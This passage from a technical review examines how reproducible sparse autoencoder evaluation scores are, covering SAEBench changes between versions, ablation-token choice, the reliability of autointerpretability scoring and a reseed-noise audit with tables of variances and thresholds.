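Another finding changed because version 1.0 added Matryoshka SAEs. In the beta, no combination of dictionary size and sparsity did well on every evaluation. Larger dictionaries had more absorption and did worse on spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether deleting a few latents can remove a bias from a classifier. Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their scores or improved as dictionaries grew. The old result still holds for the designs in the beta, so metric drift isn't needed to explain this change either.

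Karvonen and colleagues kept a good record of these changes. They left the December text below the update, and Neuronpedia offers the old and new results as separate releases. The labels can be confusing, though, because the results published with version 1.0 in March are labeled "Jan 25".

### Two tests for absorption

Absorption scores can also differ because SAEBench doesn't use the same test as *A is for Absorption* (2024), the original paper on the subject. Both tests use the task of recognising a token's first letter. A simple classifier, called a probe, is trained to predict the letter from the language model's activations, and its weights give a direction in activation space. The code identifies the SAE's main latents for that letter, collects the tokens on which these latents fail but the probe succeeds, and checks whether another latent has absorbed the missing information.

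The original test requires that ablating the other latent have a minimum effect on the language model. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how much the latent contributes along the probe's direction. In the version their blog post describes, the latent's direction must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe's, and the latent must supply at least 40% of the activation's length along the probe's direction.

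For example, suppose the activation has a length of 10 along the probe's direction. A latent with a value of 8 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 contributes 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, or 48%, so SAEBench counts it as absorption. But in a late layer, the model may already have copied the first letter from this token to the position where that information is used. Ablating the latent then has no effect, so the original test doesn't count the same latent as absorption.

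Karvonen and colleagues changed the criterion because they wanted a test that works at every layer. This is a sensible choice for a benchmark, but it means that an absorption rate from SAEBench can't be compared directly with one from the original paper. The new criterion doesn't explain the ReLU reversal, because the beta already used it.

### A second version of sparse probing

After publishing the SAEBench paper, the team added another version of sparse probing, the evaluation that tests whether a classifier can recognise a concept from only *k* latents. The original version uses 5 datasets. The new one, called sae-probes, uses 113 and also fits the classifier differently, choosing the strength of its regularization by cross-validation. (Regularization discourages large weights, and cross-validation tests each candidate strength on data held back from fitting.)

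The repeat runs by Chanin on one Gemma Scope SAE included both versions, and the average accuracies show how much the choice can matter.

| Version | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sparse probing | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| sae-probes | 0.763 | 0.800 |

Switching to sae-probes raises the score by 4.1 points with one latent and lowers it by 5.2 points with five, so no fixed correction can convert one version's scores into the other's. Going from one latent to five appears to improve the SAE's score by 13 points under the original version, but by less than 4 under the new one. Since the datasets and the classifier both changed, it's impossible to tell from these averages which change caused the differences.

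The developers kept both versions under separate names, which prevents confusion as long as papers use the full name. "Sparse probing accuracy from SAEBench" was unambiguous when the paper came out, but now it could refer to either version. The package page still describes a suite of eight evaluations but lists nine.

The page also warns that the repository will change as SAELens and other libraries do. It directs readers who want to reproduce the paper's results to a separate branch, `stable_paper_version`, in which the developers have fixed the version of every library. The ordinary package includes the paper's default settings, such as the number of sequences, but may run with newer libraries, so a change in how SAELens loads an SAE could still affect the score.

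### Two faults in one researcher's pipeline

Release notes cover code that many people share. Researchers also write analysis code for a single paper, and faults in that code usually become public only if the researcher discloses them. Noël described two such faults, both of which had changed published numbers.

The first affected confidence intervals. Noël computed these by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random many times and seeing how much the result varies. A computer takes its random numbers from a long sequence determined entirely by a starting value, the seed. Noël's code used one sequence for all the intervals. An unrelated calculation added early in the program used up some of the numbers, so every later interval was computed from a different part of the sequence and shifted slightly.

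The new intervals were as valid as the old ones, so the shift was, strictly speaking, reseed noise. But fixing the seed, the usual way to make results repeatable, didn't prevent it. Noël then derived a separate seed for each interval from that interval's inputs, so calculations elsewhere in the program no longer affect the interval.

The other fault was more serious. To compare six SAEs, Noël drew a random sample of 240 latents from those active in all six. If a rerun changed the list of active latents by one, the code drew an almost entirely different sample. Noël fixed this by drawing from a fixed set of latent identifiers instead of from the list. For instance, if every latent has a permanent place in a random order and the code takes the first 240 active ones, losing one latent replaces only one member of the sample.

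Noël corrected the sampler and produced new result files, but the code that supplied the paper's numbers kept reading the old ones. It compared a result for Gemma 2 on one body of text with a result on a larger one, and the two samples shared only 7 of their 240 latents, about the overlap expected if both were drawn independently from 8,200 latents. An earlier version of the paper attributed the difference to the larger body of text, but it was a difference between two samples.

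A commit history would have been misleading here, because it would have shown the date of the sampler fix, and a reader could reasonably have assumed that all later numbers were correct. Noël's pipeline also checks that each number in the manuscript matches its source file, but this can't detect that the file is out of date. Noël regenerated the affected numbers and added a check that allows two result files to be compared only if their samples share at least 80% of their latents, which means at least 192 for a sample of 240.

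## Experiments that vary evaluation settings on the same autoencoders

Software records show that evaluation code has changed, but they rarely show how much the change affected a score. An experiment can measure this by scoring the same SAEs again after changing one evaluation setting. Two studies from the summer of 2026 did this with scores for individual latents. Noël varied the token at which an ablation takes place. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text, the examples and the language model used for autointerpretability scores.

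### Measuring a latent where it fires hardest

To see whether a latent matters, Noël switches it off at one token and measures how much the language model's prediction of the next token changes. If the latent has activation *a* and decoder direction **d**, the code replaces the residual stream vector **h** with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - a\,\mathbf{d}$$

and records the KL divergence between the original prediction and the new one. Someone has to decide which token to use, because a latent usually fires on many. In six Gemma Scope SAEs, the median latent fired on 31 to 367 tokens of the evaluation text, depending on the SAE.

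Researchers usually ablate a latent at the token where its activation is highest. Each SAE computes its own activations, so the peak may fall on a different token in a different SAE. Suppose two SAEs both have a latent for river names. In the first, the latent peaks on "Danube" in the middle of a stock phrase, where the next word is obvious and ablation hardly changes the prediction. In the second, it peaks on "Nile" where the sentence could continue in many ways, and the same ablation changes the prediction a lot. The second latent looks more important, although the difference may come entirely from the two sentences.

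### Six SAEs with the same starting weights

Testing this requires SAEs whose latents correspond to each other, which ordinary training doesn't provide. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Only 30% of latents were shared across seeds for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs did.

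Noël therefore trained six TopK SAEs from identical starting weights, so latents with the same number started as the same direction in all six. One SAE was the reference. Two had decoders constrained to stay close to their random starting directions, one more strictly than the other. Of the remaining three, one had a learning rate ten times lower, one had half as many active latents (41 instead of 82), and one was trained on the text in a different order. Noël trained one set of six for Gemma 2 2B and another for Gemma 3 1B, with 12 million training tokens per SAE.

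On 384 sequences of 512 tokens, two of these SAEs had the same top token for only 13.9% of latents on Gemma 2 and 11.3% on Gemma 3. The Gemma 2 figure is about four times the 3.5% expected from picking at random among the tokens where each latent fires. Even so, an evaluation that uses each latent's top token would test the two SAEs on different tokens for most latents.

Agreement fell with more evaluation text, because longer samples add candidate tokens. On Gemma 2, it dropped from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536. Two teams that evaluate the same SAE on different amounts of text may therefore ablate the same latent at different tokens, even if their code is identical.

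To find out how much this affects a comparison, Noël split the variance of the measured effects into components. Some latents have large effects in every SAE, and some SAEs have larger effects for every latent. The component of interest is the interaction between latent and SAE. If latents P and Q have effects of 4 and 2 in one SAE and 5 and 3 in another, there is no interaction, because the second SAE adds 1 to both. If the effects in the second SAE are 2 and 4 instead, the difference between the SAEs is entirely interaction. A reader would normally take a large interaction to mean that different latents matter in different SAEs.

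Noël measured the interaction twice on the same latents. The first measurement used each SAE's own top tokens. The second used a common set of tokens for each latent across all six SAEs, chosen by ranking tokens on the latent's lowest activation in any of the six.

| Model | Latents | Interaction, own top tokens | Interaction, common tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

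Most of the apparent disagreement disappears when the SAEs are tested on the same tokens. The code sets negative estimates to zero, so the 0.0% for the interaction only means that Noël could not distinguish it from zero, and some disagreement may remain.

The common tokens exist only for latents that fire in all six SAEs at the same place, which excluded 45% of the latents on Gemma 2 and 65% on Gemma 3. Others were excluded because they had too few tokens. These exclusions can't explain the fall in the table, because both columns use the same latents, but they limit which latents the result covers. The excluded latents tend to be those whose top tokens vary most. Across all the sampled latents, the interaction with own top tokens was 18.4% on Gemma 2 and 24.8% on Gemma 3, and nobody knows how much of that a common token would remove.

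The rule for picking the common tokens could also make the result look better than it is. It ranks tokens by their lowest activation across the six SAEs, which favours tokens where all six respond strongly and avoids those they disagree about. Noël tested a second rule that starts from every SAE's own top tokens, keeps those where the latent fires at least weakly in all six, and ranks them by average activation. The interaction on Gemma 2 was still 0.0%, but on Gemma 3 it fell only from 11.9% to 6.3%, based on just 36 latents. Fixing the token therefore clearly works on Gemma 2. It also helps on Gemma 3, but how much depends on the rule used to choose the token.

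### Released SAEs and a retracted conclusion

Noël's SAEs were trained on 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope, so the disagreement over tokens might result from poor training. Noël checked this on six Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, with three dictionary sizes and two sparsity targets. Latents in different SAEs have no common numbering, so Noël paired two latents when each one's decoder direction was the other's closest match.

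Across the 15 pairs of SAEs, matched latents had the same top token 30% to 48% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on how similar the latents' directions were. In one pair, it was 11.2% for cosine similarities between 0.5 and 0.6, and 60.2% above 0.9. Even latents with almost identical directions in two well-trained SAEs often have different top tokens. Overall agreement was still much higher than among Noël's own SAEs, so the 13.9% does not apply to released SAEs.

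The released SAEs don't share starting weights, so they can't show whether a common token would fix the comparison. The only evidence on that question comes from the small SAEs, on two models from one family. Noël argues that SAEs with the same starting weights are the most similar SAEs anyone would compare, so the interaction should be larger in practice. This is plausible, but poorly trained SAEs may also differ in ways that well-trained ones don't.

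In an earlier version of the paper, Noël tested each SAE on its own top tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent. Noël retracted this after the common-token experiment, because the SAEs had been tested on different tokens. The retraction is good evidence that this mistake is easy to make, since the numbers behind the old conclusion were computed correctly.

Noël's paper still includes one figure from the old analysis, which attributes 67.4% of the variance to differences between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE. The exact value is doubtful because it comes from the decomposition that the newer one replaced and was computed on the smallest evaluation text. If it is even roughly right, the choice of token matters more than the choice of SAE. Noël could not find out why tokens differ. The token's position in the sequence and the latent's activation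 there together explained only 0.5% of these differences.

### A result that changes sign

Another choice is whether to account for the size of the intervention. Ablating a latent removes a vector from the residual stream, and the higher the latent's activation, the larger that vector is. In Noël's data, the median size of the removed vector rose from 3.60 for the tenth of latents that fire least often to 14.76 for the tenth that fire most often.

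Noël compared 40 rarely firing latents from a trained SAE with 35 latents that fired about as often in an untrained, random SAE. Noël paired each latent from the trained SAE with every latent from the random one, calculated the ratio of effects for each pair, and reported the median. A ratio above 1 favours the trained SAE.

| Measure | Ratio, trained to random | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
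| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL divergence ÷ size of the removed vector | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

Both rows use the same latents and ablations, but the trained latents matter less than random ones with the first measure and more with the second. Both intervals exclude 1, so a paper could report either result as statistically significant.

For example, suppose that ablating a trained latent removes a vector of length 2 and gives a KL divergence of 0.02, while ablating a random latent removes a vector of length 6 and gives 0.03. The trained latent has two thirds of the random latent's effect, but twice its effect per unit of length. The two ratios in the table suggest that the vectors removed from the random SAE were typically about two and a half times as long as those removed from the trained one.

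Noël prefers the second measure, which is better for testing how sensitive the language model is to a direction, while the first is better for testing how much a latent contributes at its actual strength. The second measure also doesn't fully remove the influence of size. For small interventions, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the size, so removing that influence would require dividing by the square, which would raise the ratio to about 4. None of the three measures is wrong, but if a paper reports only "causal effect", readers can't tell which one it used.

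Sparsity also distorts comparisons of ablation effects. Noël compared each of the four SAEs with free decoders to each of the two with restricted decoders. Across these eight pairings, the ratio of their effects ranged from 1.007 to 2.297. The highest ratios came from the SAE with 41 active latents per token. Each of its latents contributes more to the reconstruction, so ablating one removes more, whether or not the SAE has found better directions.

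These results need some caution because the samples are small and a few latents can dominate them. In one sample of 240 latents, removing one latent cut a ratio of variances from 42.1 to 7.2. Noël withdrew five claims during the project and reports that every explanation that held up on 96 sequences failed on 384.

### Four scores for explanations

Van der Ben and colleagues studied four versions of autointerpretability scoring, in which one language model writes an explanation of a latent and another tests it.

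- **Simulation:** the scoring model predicts the latent's activations from the explanation, and the score is the correlation with the real ones.
- **Detection:** the model picks out the texts on which the latent fires from a set that also contains random texts.
- **Fuzzing:** the model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.
- **Purity:** the model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the score is high if the latent fires most strongly on the texts that do.

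They scored about 250 latents per experiment from SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, varying one setting at a time. The text came from the Pile, C4 (web text), Wikipedia or computer code. The examples shown to the explaining model were 10 texts drawn at random from the 100 on which the latent fired most strongly, and they repeated this draw five times. The explaining model was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini. They also had each explanation paraphrased three times. For comparison, they scored BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs with these settings fixed.

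Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the first variance is between latents and the second is within the same latent when the setting changes. If the variances are 0.09 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.9, and a latent's score is mostly about the latent. If they are the other way round, the ICC is 0.1 and the score is mostly about the setting. The estimate can also fall slightly below zero when latents differ no more than chance would produce. Van der Ben and colleagues regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Their results for Pythia were as follows.

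| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |

Rewording an explanation has little effect on simulation and detection scores, but changing the examples or the text almost completely changes which latents score well. This can happen even when the explanations are similar. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Its detection score was 0.650 every time.

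Fuzzing is unreliable in every row, but this may partly reflect how the study implemented it. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If hardly any latent scores above chance, the variance between latents is tiny, so the ICC has to be low.

### How much of the variance comes from the architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much variance comes from each setting and how much from the SAE architecture. They state in the text that the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia and architecture for less than 7%, but the full table in their appendix gives 50% and 2%. With either pair of numbers, the draw accounts for far more variance than architecture.

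| Model and score | Text | Draw | Explaining model | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
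| Apertus, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The four settings together contribute more than architecture in every row. The main exception to the claim that architecture is negligible is detection on Apertus, where architecture contributes 15%, more than the explaining model or the paraphrase. The setting that contributes most is the draw for simulation and purity, the text for detection, and either the text or the paraphrase for fuzzing, depending on the model.

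The rows add up to about 100% without a share for differences between latents, although the model given in the paper includes a term for them. The percentages therefore seem to be shares of the variation that remains after those differences are removed, not of all the variation in the scores.

The average simulation scores also look quite different from draw to draw, which is odd. If the code picks examples at random and separately for each latent, chance should usually move the average over more than 150 latents by only 0.02 or 0.03.

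| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

The averages differ by about 0.6 and follow the same pattern on two unrelated language models, as do purity scores. Something about each draw must have affected all latents alike. A random seed that picked the same places from every latent's list of 100 texts could do this, though the paper doesn't discuss it. If so, the draw's large share partly reflects the five particular draws used. These common shifts don't fully explain that share, because removing them would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia only to about 0.12.

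Researchers rank SAE architectures by the average score over many latents, and noise that affects each latent separately mostly cancels out in an average. Chanin found that the average autointerpretability score of one Gemma Scope SAE varied by only 0.5% between random seeds. The choice of architecture can therefore account for 2% of the variance in scores even when the averages clearly differ. On Pythia, the ReLU SAE averaged 0.756 on simulation and the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.602, a far larger difference than sampling a few hundred latents would explain.

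Shifts that affect all latents don't cancel out, and the study has another example besides the draws. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same BatchTopK SAE on Apertus in several experiments, with text from the Pile and explanations by Gemini Flash. The SAE's average detection score was 0.617 in the experiment on explaining models and between 0.694 and 0.703 in three others. The experiments used different random samples of latents, but that alone can't account for a gap of about 0.08. One possible cause is the scoring model. The paper names Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, but its description of the experiment on explaining models mentions "a fixed, but different model".

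That gap is as large as the biggest difference between architectures on the same score, which was 0.700 for BatchTopK against 0.618 for ReLU. This architecture difference is at least half a standard deviation, since neither SAE's scores had a standard deviation above 0.152. That is a medium effect by the paper's own scale, although the paper describes all the architecture effects on Apertus as small. The difference could be a real advantage for BatchTopK or could come from the same unexplained shift. The scores aren't enough to tell which, and this supports the paper's warning about comparisons between papers better than the variance shares do.

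The architecture comparison on Apertus has another weakness. According to the appendix, the ReLU SAE has about 4,000 active latents per token and the other two have about 160, yet the ReLU SAE's simulation score falls between theirs. Either these scores barely change with a 25-fold difference in L0, or the effects of sparsity and architecture happened to cancel out.

### Specialized latents or noisy scores

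A reliable score can still have a low ICC across text collections. A latent that responds to legal phrases should be easier to explain on contracts than on computer code, and a good score would reflect this. One Pythia latent got explanations about bacteria and diseases on three of the collections and about computer viruses on code, and both are probably accurate for the text they were based on.

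Van der Ben and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that scores are also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. They cite the overlap between the ten best-scoring latents on each, which was 0.68 times the overlap expected by chance. This is weak evidence. The appendix lists the same 0.68 as Pythia's figure for all four collections together, with a confidence interval of 0 to 2.63. With about 190 latents, two random sets of ten share about half a latent on average, so a single shared latent would give a ratio of about 1.9.

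All the draws come from the Pile, so specialization can't explain why simulation scores change so much between them. If new examples from the same collection already change how the latents rank, a similar change between collections doesn't show that the latents are specialized. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment on text collections used the ten strongest examples instead of a random ten from the top hundred.

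The averages suggest that the text also has a real effect, but the effect differs by score. On Pythia, the average simulation score fell from 0.705 on the Pile to 0.567 on code, the text least similar to the SAE's training text, while the average detection score rose from 0.655 to 0.688. A researcher testing whether latents are harder to explain on unfamiliar text would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two scores.

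*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the earlier paper that introduced detection and fuzzing, reports that it makes little difference whether the text comes from the dataset used to train the SAE. This seems to contradict the findings above, but both can be true if the earlier result concerns average scores, since an average can stay the same while the ranking of individual latents changes.

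### A flaw that never varies

Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that van der Ben's design, which varies the evaluation settings, can't detect a flaw common to all of them, because such a flaw adds no variance.

Chen found such a flaw in fuzzing results on Neuronpedia. The code that builds the test marks an average of 1.9 tokens in texts where the latent fires and 3.6 in texts where it doesn't. A rule that only counts marked tokens, given how many are marked in texts where the latent doesn't fire, averaged 96.9% accuracy across the two kinds of text. The language models that had read the explanations scored 83.8%. A high fuzzing score on these tests therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is good.

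The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of text had similar marks, the score from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two original scoring models, changed by only 0.001. The gap between two Gemma Scope SAEs also barely changed. Chen concludes that we can learn little about an explanation from the level of such a score, but that published rankings haven't been shown to be wrong.

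Chen also measured how the choice of text excerpts affects simulation scores for 43 latents of a GPT-2 SAE, using a commercial model called Jev as the scorer. Cutting the excerpts from 64 tokens to 17 raised the score by 0.084, while centring them on the latent's peak lowered it by only 0.006. A paper that used short excerpts would therefore make explanations of the same latents look clearly better.

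### Reconstruction and loss scores

The percentages in these studies don't apply to explained variance or delta loss. Noël's problem arises because the test token depends on the SAE. Reconstruction scores avoid this because evaluators run every SAE on the same tokens and average over all of them instead of picking a peak. Van der Ben's problem comes largely from small samples, with ten examples per latent, whereas a reconstruction score typically uses hundreds of thousands of tokens.

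Reconstruction scores also depend less on individual latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear across training seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others contribute little, and as a group they lie in similar regions of activation space across seeds. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same explained variance even though many of their latents don't match.

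Some of the lessons carry over. The sign flip depends on what the evaluator divides by, and loss recovered has the same weakness because its denominator changes with the site and the type of ablation. Scores can also change with which positions the evaluator counts. Gao and colleagues found that activations at first positions are exceptionally easy to reconstruct relative to their size, but that replacing them with reconstructions raises the loss more than it does at other positions. Including first positions could therefore improve an SAE's reconstruction score while worsening its loss score.

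Settings that change the activations can affect every kind of score. Chen recomputed latents' activations on stored GPT-2 excerpts and found that their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.978 with a BOS token and 0.082 without it. An evaluator who left the token out would be scoring activations almost unrelated to Neuronpedia's, and averaging over more text would not help.

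## Repeat runs of an unchanged benchmark

Suppose an SAE scores 0.344 in a published table and 0.302 in a new evaluation. Whether the gap is evidence of metric drift depends on how much the score varies when only the random seed changes. If reruns often differ by 0.04, seed variation could explain the gap. If they stay within 0.001, something in the pipeline or the SAE has almost certainly changed.

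The main measurement of this spread is an audit that Chanin published in May 2026. Chanin also co-authored the SAEBench paper and was one of two people who implemented its absorption test. The audit omits that test because the test diagnoses one fault instead of measuring general quality. Chanin also co-wrote the synthetic benchmark that supplies the audit's known answers. Chanin's involvement in both benchmarks has little bearing on the noise figures, which anyone can check by rerunning the code. But the conclusions about which scores track the truth depend on how closely the synthetic benchmark resembles a real language model.

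### The design of the audit

Chanin measured reseed noise by running the evaluations five times on each of four released SAEs. Two were Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 and 16,000 latents, and the other two were for GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. Every run used a new seed and recomputed the language model's activations instead of reading stored ones.

A repeatable score can still fail to distinguish between SAEs, so Chanin also trained two sets of SAEs and scored them at intervals. One set covered two very different designs, with two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, each with 28 checkpoints over 1.5 billion tokens. The other had four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single training setting. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds to separate the effect of the setting from random variation between training runs.

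The last test used synthetic data, for which the true directions are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) and ranked them by how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. A good benchmark should produce a similar ranking.

### Noise in each score

Sparse probing and sae-probes test a classifier that uses only *k* latents, and autointerpretability tests written explanations. The other scores in the table need a longer description.

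RAVEL's cause score measures how often an edit to the latents changes the intended fact, and its isolation score measures how often the edit leaves other facts unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues average the two to get the disentanglement score.

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a bias. For example, a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses might train only on male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The code then deletes the *N* latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on balanced data. If accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, and an unbiased classifier would reach 90%, the deletion closes 9 points of the 30-point gap and the score is 0.3.

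Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. The code deletes the *N* latents that matter most to one class. The score is the accuracy lost on that class minus the average loss on the others, so losses of 10 and 2 percentage points would give a score of 0.08.

These are Chanin's results for the larger Gemma Scope SAE.

| Score | Deviation as % of mean | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
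|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 1 | 0.2% | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
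| SCR, *N* = 10 | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP looks worse in percentages than in absolute terms. Its standard deviation at *N* = 50 is about the same as SCR's at *N* = 500, but the TPP score is much closer to zero.

RAVEL's disentanglement score is the average of its cause and isolation scores, but it varies much less between runs than either of them. The cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. It is actually 0.001, so the errors must nearly cancel. This could happen if some runs edit the latents more aggressively than others, since such edits change more of the intended facts but also damage more of the facts that should stay the same.

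### The minimum reliable difference

The last column of the table shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each run once, must be before the gap is probably more than noise. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the variance of their difference is σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2 σ. If σ is known exactly, 95% of the differences between two equally good SAEs would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 σ, or about 2.77σ.

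But Chanin had only an estimate *s* from five runs, which could easily be too low. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold is 0.035. If one SAE scores 0.74 and another 0.72, the gap of 0.02 is below the threshold, so a single run of each can't show which is better.

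Averaging over several runs lowers the threshold. With *S* runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula is

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

The paper puts the result at roughly 1.6*s* for three runs and 1.0*s* for five, but the formula gives 2.27*s* and 1.46*s*. With three runs of each SAE, the gap of 0.02 is well above the paper's threshold of 0.014 but slightly below the correct one, which is just over 0.020. Five runs of each would be enough, because they lower the correct threshold to 0.013. They are also practical, since the whole noise study took about 40 hours on one data-centre GPU and $30 in fees for the language model that scored explanations.

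The thresholds don't transfer reliably to other SAEs. Chanin writes that the standard deviations differ by up to about a factor of two across the four SAEs, but the paper's tables contain larger differences. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation is 0.007 on the Llama SAE and 0.060 on the GPT-2 one. For sparse probing with one latent, it ranges from 0.003 to 0.009, though with only five runs per estimate, chance might explain this range. Each threshold also covers only one comparison. Ten equally good SAEs form 45 pairs, and about two would exceed the threshold by chance.

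Karvonen and colleagues require every SAEBench metric to be deterministic, which normally means fixing the seed. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make its score more precise. In a variant of the autointerpretability test, Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents in every run instead of drawing new ones. On the larger Gemma Scope SAE, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, and the mean rose from 0.839 to 0.846. The second mean varies less between runs, but it describes only one sample of latents, and repeating the run can't show how typical that sample is.

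### Why reconstruction scores are different

None of the benchmark scores for SAE quality was both as stable as mean squared error and as good at telling SAEs apart. Chanin tested this on four very different SAEs using a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the spread in scores between SAEs by the variation between checkpoints of the same SAE. A ratio of 1 means that the differences between SAEs are no larger than the variation between checkpoints.

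The Matryoshka variants are more like the SAEs that researchers usually compare. For these, Chanin calculated what share of the variance in each score came from the variant rather than the training seed or the checkpoint. A share above 20% would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The last column below gives the average rank correlation between seeds, which is 1 if the variants rank in the same order for all three seeds.

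| Score | Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance due to variant | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 | 39% | 1.00 |
| Explained variance | 14.2 | 39% | 1.00 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 | 12% | 0.87 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 8.4 | 16% | 0.73 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 1 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 27% | 0.67 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 4.2 | 5% | −0.33 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 | 25% | 0.20 |
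| Autointerpretability | 1.8 | 16% | 0.67 |

The range for sae-probes covers several values of *k*. On the Matryoshka variants, the scores based on the language model's output are less precise than mean squared error, so the finding applies most clearly to scores that compare activations directly, and it concerns only precision. Mean squared error favoured the same variant with all three seeds, but sae-probes with five latents consistently favoured a different one.

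The audit does not report how much reconstruction scores vary when the benchmark is rerun with a different random seed. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) trained each kind of SAE 13 times on a one-layer language model, and the standard deviation of explained variance was about 0.001. That is the variation from retraining the SAE, and an unchanged SAE's scores should usually vary no more than this when it is rescored on a similar amount of text.

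A change of formula can shift explained variance by far more than repeat runs do. Heimersheim's missing mean subtraction raised one clustering score from 0.857 to 0.889, about 32 times the spread that Baker and Li found, although on a different model. Averaging over a hundred runs would reduce noise of 0.001 to 0.0001 but would not reduce the error of 0.032.

For the noisiest scores, variation between runs can hide the effect of a code change. A change that moved SCR with 500 latents by 0.04 would probably go unnoticed in single runs, because the threshold is 0.086.

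### Checking against published scores

Chanin compared nine scores for the smaller Gemma Scope SAE, each averaged over five runs, with the results that Karvonen and colleagues had published for it. This is a direct test for drift between two uses of the same benchmark. The last column below is the gap that would be surprising without drift. It equals 3.04 standard deviations, assuming that each published score comes from a single run. (The listed gaps come from unrounded scores.)

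| Score | Chanin | Published | Gap | Standard deviation | Surprising gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.756 | 0.760 | −0.003 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | 0.871 | 0.878 | −0.007 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| TPP, *N* = 2 | 0.009 | 0.009 | +0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.037 | 0.025 | +0.012 | 0.015 | 0.046 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.138 | 0.140 | −0.002 | 0.025 | 0.076 |
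| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.400 | 0.394 | +0.005 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.287 | 0.284 | +0.004 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
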